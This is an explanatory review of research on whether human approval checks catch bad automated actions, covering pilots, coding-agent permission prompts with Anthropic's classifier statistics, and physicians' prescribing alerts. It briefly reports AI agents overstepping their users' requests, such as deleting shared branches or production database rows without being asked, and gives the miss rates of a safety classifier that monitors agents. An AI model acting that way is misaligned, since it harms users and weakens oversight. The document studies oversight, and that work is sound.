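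The experiment tested people shortly after the lesson, so the benefit may fade. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians who had taken a course on AI still did worse when given flawed advice. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Seeing a system make errors may be more effective than being told it can. Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments on industrial process control in which people who had encountered the system's errors during training checked it more afterwards.

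### Why accountability may work where a responsibility notice fails

Kupfer and colleagues had good reason to expect their responsibility notice to work. They cite a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people in a flight simulation showed less automation bias when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?*, provides similar evidence. Fifty-two students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. They made more errors with the less reliable aid, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

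Responsibility means that a task is yours, whereas accountability means that you have to answer to someone for how you did it. Skipping a check becomes risky if someone will compare your decisions with the evidence. A notice about responsibility doesn't make skipping a check riskier unless people expect someone to follow up.

This explanation doesn't entirely fit the recruitment experiment, because participants who read the responsibility notice also expected to answer questions about their reasoning, though the experimenters never asked any. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which accountability improved decisions when people had to answer for the process but not when they had to answer for the outcome. But questions about reasoning are about the process, so if that research applied here, the notice should have worked. Kupfer and colleagues also suggest that people in any experiment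 expect the researchers to evaluate them, which would have made the control group feel accountable too.

What people are accountable for may matter more. A recruiter who only has to explain a choice can point to the dashboard's high rating, which will sound reasonable even if the rating is wrong. That excuse won't help someone whose errors will be counted. This would explain why accountability for accuracy worked in the flight simulator, although no experiment here compared the two kinds of accountability directly.

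Professional pilots were harder to influence than students. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, holding airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because pilots already feel accountable for their flights, but their own sense of accountability was related to how they performed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, likewise found that students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Among Skitka's students, those who felt that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of omission (a correlation of 0.44) and commission (about 0.6). These findings about how accountable people felt are all correlations, and a conscientious person may both feel accountable and check more.

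Organisations can't easily give people a sense of accountability, but they can have someone review the quality of people's checks. Kupfer and colleagues suggest pointing out deliberately planted errors to people who miss them, which would give people direct experience of the system's failures and a reason to expect that someone will notice if they stop checking.

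## Do people who must approve each machine action catch the bad ones?

People who must approve each machine action usually miss the bad ones if the requests come often and are hard to read. In the largest test so far, people refused about one dangerous command in seven. In a smaller experiment with fewer and plainer requests, participants stopped roughly three in five of the actions they should have.

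### Management by consent in the cockpit

Aviation researchers studied approval gates long before coding agents existed, under the name "management by consent". The automation proposes a goal or an action and carries it out only if the pilot agrees. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether pilots can tell when to withhold consent. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic controllers' instructions on where and how high to fly. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse the proposal or step in.

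The research looked ahead to data link, a system in which controllers send clearances as digital messages that cockpit computers can load automatically. An earlier conference paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), explains how the conflicts differ.

| | Goal conflict | Implementation conflict |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | The clearance itself | The way the automation carries it out |
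| Forms | The clearance clashes with a regulation or another constraint on the flight, or is impossible | The automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or does the task in an unexpected way |
| Example | An instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft | A change of runway that also deletes the altitude limits for the descent |
| How pilots did | Often missed it | Missed it more often, above all when the automation did more than they expected |

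The runway example comes from *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001). When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers delete the altitude limits already programmed for the descent, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, controllers still expect the aircraft to respect those limits. Pilots often did not notice the deletion, which they had not requested.

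Time pressure and poor displays made detection worse. Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the computer page with the information they needed still missed the error, so getting approvers to open the evidence isn't always enough. Olson blames these misses on a cluttered page full of similar-looking numbers. He notes that people often find a picture easier to interpret than figures when they have to combine several values, as in judging a descent path.

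The comparison between goal and implementation conflicts rests on only eight scenarios, each with a different conflict, and some may have been harder than others. The general finding is stronger because these were professionals flying their own type of aircraft, and they often consented to things they would presumably have refused had they understood them.

### Why pilots consented to what they had not understood

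A pilot can discover a conflict by knowing what should happen and checking for it, or by noticing something odd on a display. According to Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, both routes failed. The pilots could not predict the automation's behaviour well enough to know what to check, and the automation gave them too little feedback on its goals and actions.

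The unrequested extras were so hard to catch because of how pilots monitor highly automated cockpits. Pilots tend not to scan all the instruments. They look at the indications that should change, to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. This works well if the automation fails to do something, because the expected change is missing. But if the automation does what the pilot expected and also does something else, the check shows nothing wrong.

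Loading clearances automatically left pilots knowing less about the aircraft's current state and less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft then climbed, this lack of knowledge delayed or misdirected their response, and some tried to troubleshoot an autopilot they presumed was faulty. Typing in a clearance by hand is tedious, but it apparently kept pilots aware of what they were agreeing to.

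Pilots with between 600 and 1,500 hours on the aircraft type were less likely to detect a problem than pilots with fewer or more hours. Olson suggests that they had forgotten part of their initial training and had not yet gained enough practical experience to make up for it.

Pilots who trusted air traffic control highly did worse, as expected if they took clearances at face value. More surprisingly, low trust in the automation also went with poor detection. A possible but speculative explanation is that pilots who distrust the automation use it less and so know less about how it behaves. The result is evidence against trying to fix approval gates by making people more suspicious of the machine. These pilots needed a better idea of what the automation was about to do.

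Many of the errors are hard to classify strictly as automation bias. The contrary evidence was in the cockpit, but a pilot had to suspect a problem before looking for it. A second "are you sure?" prompt would have sent the pilot back to the same display with the same expectations. Even a second person may add little. Olson cites research in which a second crew member who had to confirm inputs caught relatively few errors, because both pilots understood the situation in the same way.

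### A dangerous command among routine prompts

A descent involves a few clearances, but a programmer using a coding agent may have to answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day. Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can write software and run commands on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's Manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

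Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how people handle permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

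The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, which is enough to calculate how many both stopped and how many neither did.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
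| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A poor reviewer can still help by catching what a better one misses, but the testers refused only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, the testers also had to answer all the routine prompts. People who saw only the few actions that a classifier flagged as doubtful might examine them much more carefully, but this test can't show whether they would.

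Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition dulls attention, but testers were missing most of the dangerous commands from the start. If those figures are right, people using a design that kept them as alert as they were in the first few minutes would still approve more than 80% of the dangerous commands.

The decline is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Unless the vendor chose at random when to show it, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts could disproportionately be people who clicked quickly.

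### What the 13.6% leaves open

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code or data of their own to lose. They may have cared much less about destructive commands there than they would on their own machines. If so, the catch rate in real use would be higher than 13.6%.

Other features of the test probably helped the testers. People tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated. The planted command was also clearly dangerous, while the bad actions of a real agent often look reasonable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering report from March 2026, describes a user who said "clean up old branches" and an agent that set about deleting branches on the shared remote copy of the project. The user may have meant only the local ones. A person skimming prompts would see a delete command shortly after asking for a clean-up,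 which is roughly what they expected.

It is hard to say whether these influences cancel out. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that the classifier would probably still do better in a more realistic test, but 13.6% can't be taken as the catch rate of programmers in general.

The larger omission is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands (the false rejection rate), so we can't tell poor judgement from a general habit of saying yes. Ordinary users reject 3% of all permission prompts. Nearly all of those prompts are presumably harmless, so users can't be rejecting much more than 3% of the harmless ones. If the testers behaved similarly, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8 overall. After 50 prompts it was about 0.2, so they were barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one. These estimates are rough because they combine data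 from two groups of people.

Even with a catch rate of 13.6%, approval prompts could be better than letting an agent act unchecked. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds. People would then catch one dangerous action for about every 7,400 prompts, and spend about ten hours doing it. Losing a production database could easily be worse than losing those ten hours. The case against approval prompts therefore depends on whether a better check is available for less effort.

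### Fewer requests, in plainer words

An independent experiment gives a more favourable picture of human approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages, spending money and deleting things. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

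One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model reviewed each action. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

People who approved each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more of the overreach than people who set rules (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Automated review blocked 14.5 points more than the rules (3.2 to 25.8). Yan's counts imply that the group with rules blocked about 40% of the overreach, so case-by-case approval blocked about 60% and automated review about 54%. The six-point gap between case-by-case approval and automated review could easily be due to chance in groups of this size, and it is much smaller than the gap Anthropic found.

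Several differences could account for this:

- There were 18 prompts at most, and the early testers in Anthropic's study may already have answered more than that.
- More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to expect it. In real use, bad actions are much rarer.
- The prompts described actions in everyday terms, and participants could compare them with a task they knew. They didn't have to work out what a line of code would do.
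- Before the simulated day began, participants had judged examples of each kind of consequence, which may have put them in the habit of thinking about permission.
- The automated reviewers were different systems facing different tasks, so the two studies don't give competing measurements of the same thing.

The rules failed mostly at the approval step. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. In this group, 148 overreach actions went ahead. Participants had approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

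This group also saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, yet approved more of the overreach. Cutting prompts therefore didn't make people more careful with the ones that remained. Yan compared three whole designs, so the experiment doesn't show why this group approved more. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

### Commands and plans in everyday use

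Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its March report. The rejection rate more than halved in a few months, but this could be because the agent improved, the users changed or people are approving more prompts by reflex.

However, users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so the same people using the same program are evidently able to say no. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely, which is probably true.

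A plan is easier to judge than a permission prompt because it describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and users can compare that with what they wanted. A permission prompt usually shows a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that such prompts don't show the command's effect on the files, and that complicated commands can be hard to interpret. Pilots had much the same trouble with clearances, because they could see the instruction but not everything the automation would do with it.

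Plans are also better timed than permission prompts. Users see a plan before the work starts, when they have just been thinking about the goal and have little to lose by changing course. A permission prompt interrupts a task already under way, often while the user is busy with something else, and refusing it delays work the user wants finished.

But the 39% figure is weak evidence about safety. Users may reject a plan for ordinary reasons, such as preferring another software library, wanting a smaller change or having explained the task badly. If many plans are unsatisfactory in these ways, users will reject many of them without considering whether they are dangerous. A fair comparison of plans with commands would require planting equally dangerous steps in both and counting how many people noticed. Experiments that make people question a plan before they accept it come closer to this than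 usage data can.

Developers' own accounts support the idea that they mostly watch for an agent doing the wrong task. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. The developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had requested.

In the same survey, 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. They may review code more carefully because they will have to maintain it and answer for it, and because it stays on the screen until they have read it, whereas an action happens once, in the middle of the work. But an agent can delete data with a command, or expose a password by reading a file, without leaving any trace in the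 finished code for a reviewer to find.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than other developers did. This is only a correlation, and heavy users may both hear of more incidents and have more prompts to get through. Still, it casts some doubt on the idea that telling people about the dangers will make them read the prompts. The sample wasn't representative, and people may not know how closely they read, so the percentages are less reliable than the contrast between code and actions.

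Some users stop answering the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either started a session this way or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. In the analysis of 290 reports, automatic approval that the user had chosen contributed to 80. An approval gate that produces hundreds of prompts can therefore fail because people remove it, even if they never misjudge a prompt.

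*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust in the agent. A company could therefore be wrong to treat a long record of approvals as permission to ask less often.

### Handing routine approvals to a classifier

Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. On August 14, 2026, it began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to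 asking the user for approval.

Anthropic's March report gives the classifier's error rates. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for the company's employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Together, the two rates suggest a d′ of around 3.6, far above the testers' rough 0.8, but the testers judged different cases and the company has changed the classifier since.

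Some of those 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, and others from actions that the company flagged afterwards. So people doing their own work do catch some real overreach, but nobody knows how much they let through, because the collection would not include dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

Anthropic also compared the two arrangements in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had consented. An AI model then graded each session on how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%.

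This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those with the most delicate work may have chosen manual approval because of it. The percentages also refer only to flagged sessions. If six of every 10,000 sessions went seriously wrong in each mode, but the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 250 of every 10,000 automatic ones, the rates would be 6% and 2.4% with no difference in safety. Nothing suggests this happened, but the comparison can't rule it out.

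Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these results, since they justify a change that lets its agent work longer without interruption. The announcement also reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The test still deserves to be taken seriously because it was controlled and included over a thousand people, and the company also published the classifier's failures. But replications by others would be very valuable, and Yan's experiment, the closest to one so far, found no clear advantage for automated review.

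Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, commented on the announcement in a blog post with the same title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He agreed that constant confirmation requests don't keep an agent safe. But he pointed out that the classifier would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims.

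An error rate of 11% matters more as agents do more. A person who approves each action limits the damage partly by being slow. Without that delay, an agent can attempt many more actions in a day, so more harmful ones could get through even if the classifier stops a larger share of them. Developers seem to want safeguards beyond better review. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible. Missing a harmful action is much less serious if the user can undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise recommends that permission prompts show whether an action can be undone, which would also help people decide which prompts deserve their time.

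Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode for everything. In its March report, it conceded that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and in its August announcement it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Anthropic has also just shown people approving 86% of dangerous commands, but manual review makes more sense if the reviewer faces only a few requests, knows the system and has a lot to lose. Yan's participants did fairly well in similar conditions. The Boeing pilots' conditions were a much closer match, and they often missed what the automation was going to do despite having few requests and expert knowledge. For a person to catch a bad production change, the prompt would have to show everything the change will affect, including anything the person didn't ask for.

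## What happens when doctors must answer an alert before they can prescribe?

Doctors dismiss most prescribing alerts, and requiring them to give a reason before dismissing one made no measurable difference in a large randomised trial. An alert that nearly blocked the order did change what doctors prescribed, but the trial of that alert ended early because four patients had to wait for drugs they needed.

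### From the rule to the log

A prescribing system contains a database of rules, such as a list of drugs that interact. When a doctor enters an order, the software compares it with the patient's record, which usually includes other current drugs and allergies and sometimes weight or laboratory results. If the order matches a rule, the software shows an alert. The doctor can change or withdraw the order, or dismiss the alert and continue. Some systems require a reason for dismissing it. The software logs the response. Researchers can't tell from the log what the doctor was thinking, so they measure something simpler, such as whether the doctor ordered the same drug again within ten minutes.

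These alert logs show whether a compulsory response makes people reconsider, but they don't measure automation bias directly. The machine's advice is usually to avoid the drug, so a doctor who clicks "continue", even without reading the alert, is rejecting that advice. A programmer who clicks "yes" without reading a coding agent's proposal is accepting it, but in both cases the click is the quickest way back to work.

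### Doctors dismiss most alerts, often rightly

Doctors at a Dutch university hospital complained about useless alerts to Heleen van der Sijs, who managed the prescribing system, and admitted that they often dismissed alerts unread. Her 2009 thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, includes her and her colleagues' 2006 review of 17 papers. In the nine papers that reported dismissal rates, clinicians generally dismissed between 49% and 96% of alerts. The main exception was alerts about serious overdoses, of which they dismissed 27%.

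Recent dismissal rates are no lower. At a Saudi hospital in 2020, doctors dismissed 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital dismissed 88% of 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts between 2019 and 2021. Half of those alerts were for the same combination of two types of blood thinner.

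A dismissal can be the right decision. The patient may have taken both drugs for years without trouble, the doctor may already have arranged blood tests, or the allergy in the record may be a mistake. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven still needed action before the patient's next regular visit. If that ratio held at the moment of prescribing, a doctor who dismissed exactly the right alerts would dismiss 91% of all alerts. A dismissal rate, like an approval rate, therefore doesn't show whether anyone is checking.

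Researchers have to review patients' records to judge whether each dismissal was appropriate. Karen Nanji and colleagues did this for outpatients, as HealthExec's *Study* describes. Clinicians had dismissed 82,889 of 157,483 alerts (53%), and about half of the dismissals were appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined interaction alerts in primary care and found that 68% of 496 sampled dismissals were appropriate. For alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that only 29% of 289 dismissals were appropriate.

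The type of alert seems to explain much of this variation. At one 793-bed teaching hospital, reviewers agreed with 98% of dismissals of duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% of dismissals of allergy alerts. But when the alert recommended a different drug because of the patient's kidney function, they agreed with only 2.2% of dismissals. Doctors' dismissals were apparently almost always right for some types of alert and almost always wrong for at least one other, so an overall average is not much help in deciding which alerts to keep.

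Most dismissals do no harm. In three studies that van der Sijs reviewed, adverse events followed between 2% and 6% of dismissed alerts. The two studies that judged whether following the alert would have prevented the event found that it rarely or never would have. Inappropriate dismissals are still worth preventing, because in intensive care they were about six times as likely as appropriate ones to be associated with actual or potential harm from a drug.

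These audits cover the alerts doctors dismissed but not the ones they accepted. As van der Sijs points out, cancelling a good order because of an alert is also a medication error. That is the error that would count as automation bias, but without a review of accepted alerts, nobody can say how often doctors gave up a drug the patient needed.

### Requiring a reason

Taking warfarin, a blood thinner, with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding. *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, the registry entry for a trial in the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals, states the hypothesis that prescribers would be less likely to combine these drugs if they had to pause and enter a specific reason.

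*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to a new alert that required a response or to the passive one that came with the commercial prescribing system. Over 16 months, clinicians did not reorder the drug after 114 of 464 new alerts (25%) and 154 of 560 passive alerts (28%). The group that had to respond did slightly worse, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

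The trial doesn't rule out that requiring a reason has some effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of inappropriate ordering runs from 0.69 to 2.16 times those in the control group. At the favourable end, the new alert would have raised the share of desired responses from 28% to about 35%. This would be a worthwhile improvement, but doctors would still have dismissed almost two alerts in three.

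Clinicians probably hadn't grown tired of this particular alert. It fired 464 times for about 980 clinicians during the trial, an average of less than once each. If alert fatigue explains the result, the fatigue must have come from all the other pop-ups in the system, and a designer can't fix that by improving one alert.

### What doctors enter in the reason box

Van der Sijs recommends asking doctors for their reasons, partly to make them rethink and partly to let pharmacists know what they considered. The trial doesn't support the idea that giving reasons makes doctors rethink, and pharmacists often learn little from what doctors enter. At six American medical centres for veterans, common entries were "no reason provided", "patient has been taking combination" and "patient being monitored", and prescribers rarely gave a clinical justification that a pharmacist could use to judge the risk.

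At the Saudi hospital, the most common reason for dismissing an alert was "Will Monitor as Recommended". Many interaction alerts recommend monitoring, so a doctor who means it isn't really rejecting the advice, though the log still records a dismissal. But the phrase is also convenient for a doctor in a hurry, and the entry alone doesn't show whether anyone ordered the tests.

Some reasons for dismissing alerts are more informative. At one hospital, a few prescribers selectively chose the option "inaccurate warning". Reviewers agreed with 40 of the 48 allergy alert dismissals that gave this reason, often because the patient had tolerated the drug before, but with none of the 15 interaction alert dismissals. The hospital could use the allergy dismissals to correct its allergy rules, but if it had accepted every "inaccurate warning", it would also have switched off correct interaction alerts.

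In a simulation with 20 prescribers, a redesigned alert that replaced the empty text box with a list of reasons led to more clinically appropriate entries. It is unclear how much this matters for patients, because prescribers who hadn't thought of a good reason could pick one from the list. Three of the 20 also thought the new layout meant they could not dismiss the alert.

### The near hard stop

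Strom's group ran a second trial at the same time, with a much stronger design. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, describes a "nearly hard stop" as blocking the order unless the clinician certifies "by a deliberately inconvenient method" that the patient needs both drugs. In this trial, the drugs were warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in people on warfarin. Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter". Doctors can usually avoid it by prescribing a different antibiotic, because few infections respond to only one, according to the slides in CCEB's *Optimizing Use of Drugs*.

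The pop-up stated that the system could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, clinicians could get round this by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a type of pneumonia that mainly affects people with weak immune systems, or by phoning the pharmacist. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the interaction, as was usual at the hospitals.

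| | Required reason | Near hard stop |
|---|---|---|
| Drug combined with warfarin | Anti-inflammatory painkiller | Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole |
| Clinicians randomised | 1,963 | 1,981 |
| Control group | Passive alert | Usual call from a pharmacist |
| Drug not reordered, new alert | 114 of 464 (25%) | 111 of 194 (57%) |
| Drug not reordered, control | 154 of 560 (28%) | 20 of 148 (14%) |

The effect was very large, but the measure may exaggerate it. The study counted a response as desired if the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. If a doctor in the control group cancelled an order because a pharmacist called half an hour later, that presumably didn't count. But if a doctor with the new alert gave up, asked a colleague and reordered the drug an hour later, that would have counted as a success.

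Clinicians still reordered the drug after 83 of the 194 alerts, and in 78 of those cases the drug was warfarin. Penn Medicine notes that about 300 of its patients a year receive both drugs, which is sometimes warranted, for instance in patients with HIV.

The stop that produced the benefit also delayed treatment for four patients. Two waited too long for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, with delays of up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The trial ran from August 2006 to February 2007, ending after six of the planned seven months. Penn Medicine stated that none of the four patients was harmed, but Strom said that the stop "actually hurt people", according to Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*.

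Hardly anyone had expected this. The university's ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the stop would so obviously protect patients that it would be unethical to leave half of the clinicians without it. As a compromise, a monitoring board reviewed each case in which the alert fired, and it ended the trial. Without that review, the hospitals might have seen only the fourfold improvement in prescribing and installed the stop everywhere.

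If clinicians with the new alert had responded like the control group, they would have withheld about 26 orders instead of 111. The stop therefore prevented roughly 85 more orders but caused four serious delays, or one for every 21 orders prevented. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how many of those orders would have caused a bleed, which prescribing data can't show. The results also don't suggest that doctors got better at telling a dangerous combination from a necessary one. The stop made them withhold orders more often, including some they should have insisted on.

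The same team ran both trials in the same health system, but the drug pairs and control groups differed, so the trials don't directly compare a required reason with a near hard stop. Still, requiring a response made no visible difference, whereas the near hard stop, which required an inconvenient detour, had a large effect. We would expect this if most doctors had already made up their minds and the alerts differed mainly in how much effort it took to go ahead.

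### Reserving the strongest alerts for the worst risks

One compromise is to block only the most dangerous orders and make the other alerts easier to dismiss. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same service to detect drug interactions. One hospital presented alerts differently according to severity, with hard stops for the most severe, while the other presented them all the same way. The logs covered 71,350 alerts over a year.

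Doctors accepted 29% of alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the hospital without them. For the most severe alerts, they accepted 100% and 34%, respectively. The 100% is largely a result of the design, since a hard stop leaves the doctor little choice. The 34% is more worrying because doctors went ahead with about two-thirds of the most dangerous combinations when those alerts looked like all the others.

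Acceptance of moderately severe alerts was also higher, at 29% against 10%. Doctors could still dismiss these, so the difference may mean that they took alerts more seriously when the display separated important ones from trivial ones. But only two hospitals took part, and they may have differed in their doctors, patients and other software. A before-and-after comparison at one hospital, or random assignment, would be much more convincing.

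When van der Sijs's group added the level of seriousness to the text of interaction alerts, doctors were better informed but dismissed more alerts. This suggests that the benefit doesn't come from the label alone. A plausible explanation is that doctors take a label such as "minor" as permission to ignore an alert, and most alerts aren't about the worst risks. A hospital that wants doctors to heed the most serious alerts may have to accept more dismissals of the less serious ones, which is fine if the severity ratings are right.

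### More alerts, and the same alerts again

The number of alerts in ordinary practice helps explain why doctors don't deliberate over each one. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The software produced about 1.6 million alerts in 431,000 patient visits, or nearly four per visit. Most were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and about a fifth were warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

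The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and less than 1% of the drug alerts. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with acceptance about 30% lower for each extra reminder. Acceptance also fell by about 10% for every five-point increase in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. These two figures apply to reminders, since acceptance of drug alerts was already too low to fall much further.

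Clinicians with more patients or more visits were no less likely to accept alerts, which suggests that the problem is what the alerts contain and how many arrive together, rather than workload. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier chart review in which the only factor associated with inappropriate dismissals of warfarin alerts was the number of non-critical alerts that appeared at the same time. These are all correlations, though, and patients with complicated illnesses both trigger more reminders and give doctors better reasons to postpone routine care.

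About a third of drug alerts were repeats for the same patient. If a clinician had dismissed the first one, the chance of dismissing a later one was 99.9%. This could be reflex or consistency. A doctor who has decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together has no reason to decide differently at every renewal. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* similarly found that the odds of accepting an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had received the drug before. That history is good evidence for the doctor, and the alert adds nothing to it. The danger is that a repeat alert looks the same as the first even if the patient's kidneys have failed in between.

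Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians respond less to an alert the longer it has been in use, as habituation would predict. They followed six new reminders and found no general decline. Responses fell only for a flu-vaccine reminder, after an early peak, probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. This is a weak test, though, because it covered only six reminders and the clinicians already received thousands a year. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

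The timing of an alert may also matter. The reminders in New York usually appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared at that moment. "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal," one explained. An alert about something else gets in the way of that goal, even if its advice is sound.

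### Can hospitals remove the useless alerts?

If irrelevant alerts teach doctors to ignore relevant ones, hospitals should remove the irrelevant ones. But a lower dismissal rate afterward doesn't prove that people are paying more attention. Ancker and colleagues mention a hospital where pharmacists' dismissal rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts. Suppose pharmacists had been dismissing 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always dismissed. They would then dismiss 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, even if they read alerts no more carefully than before. The change would still save them time. To show that it also improved their attention, a study would have to find that they accepted more of the alerts the hospital kept.

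Choosing which alerts to remove is also hard, because a surgeon may learn something from an alert that is useless to a heart specialist. Van der Sijs asked doctors and hospital pharmacists about 24 interaction alerts that colleagues often dismissed, and found few that the hospital could safely turn off for everyone.

Machine learning could in principle make these choices case by case. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, describes systems that learn how individual prescribers respond to alerts and use this to decide which ones to suppress. It reports that this is feasible at single sites, but that doesn't show that patients are safer. In the audit of kidney alerts, doctors dismissed 78% of the alerts but were right to do so in only 29% of the sampled cases, so a filter trained on dismissals would learn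 to hide many alerts that doctors needed to see. To avoid this, developers would have to train it on expert judgements of whether each dismissal was justified, which are slow and expensive to collect.

Better alert rules may help as much as better filters. In two of the older studies that van der Sijs reviewed, 37% and 39% of alerts were false alarms. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot randomised trial from 2022 and 2023, used a small set of alerts about two newer blood thinners that the team had designed with the alerts' users. Of 243 alerts, 16 (6.6%) were false alerts caused by incomplete data. Accurate alerts may still fail to change prescribing.

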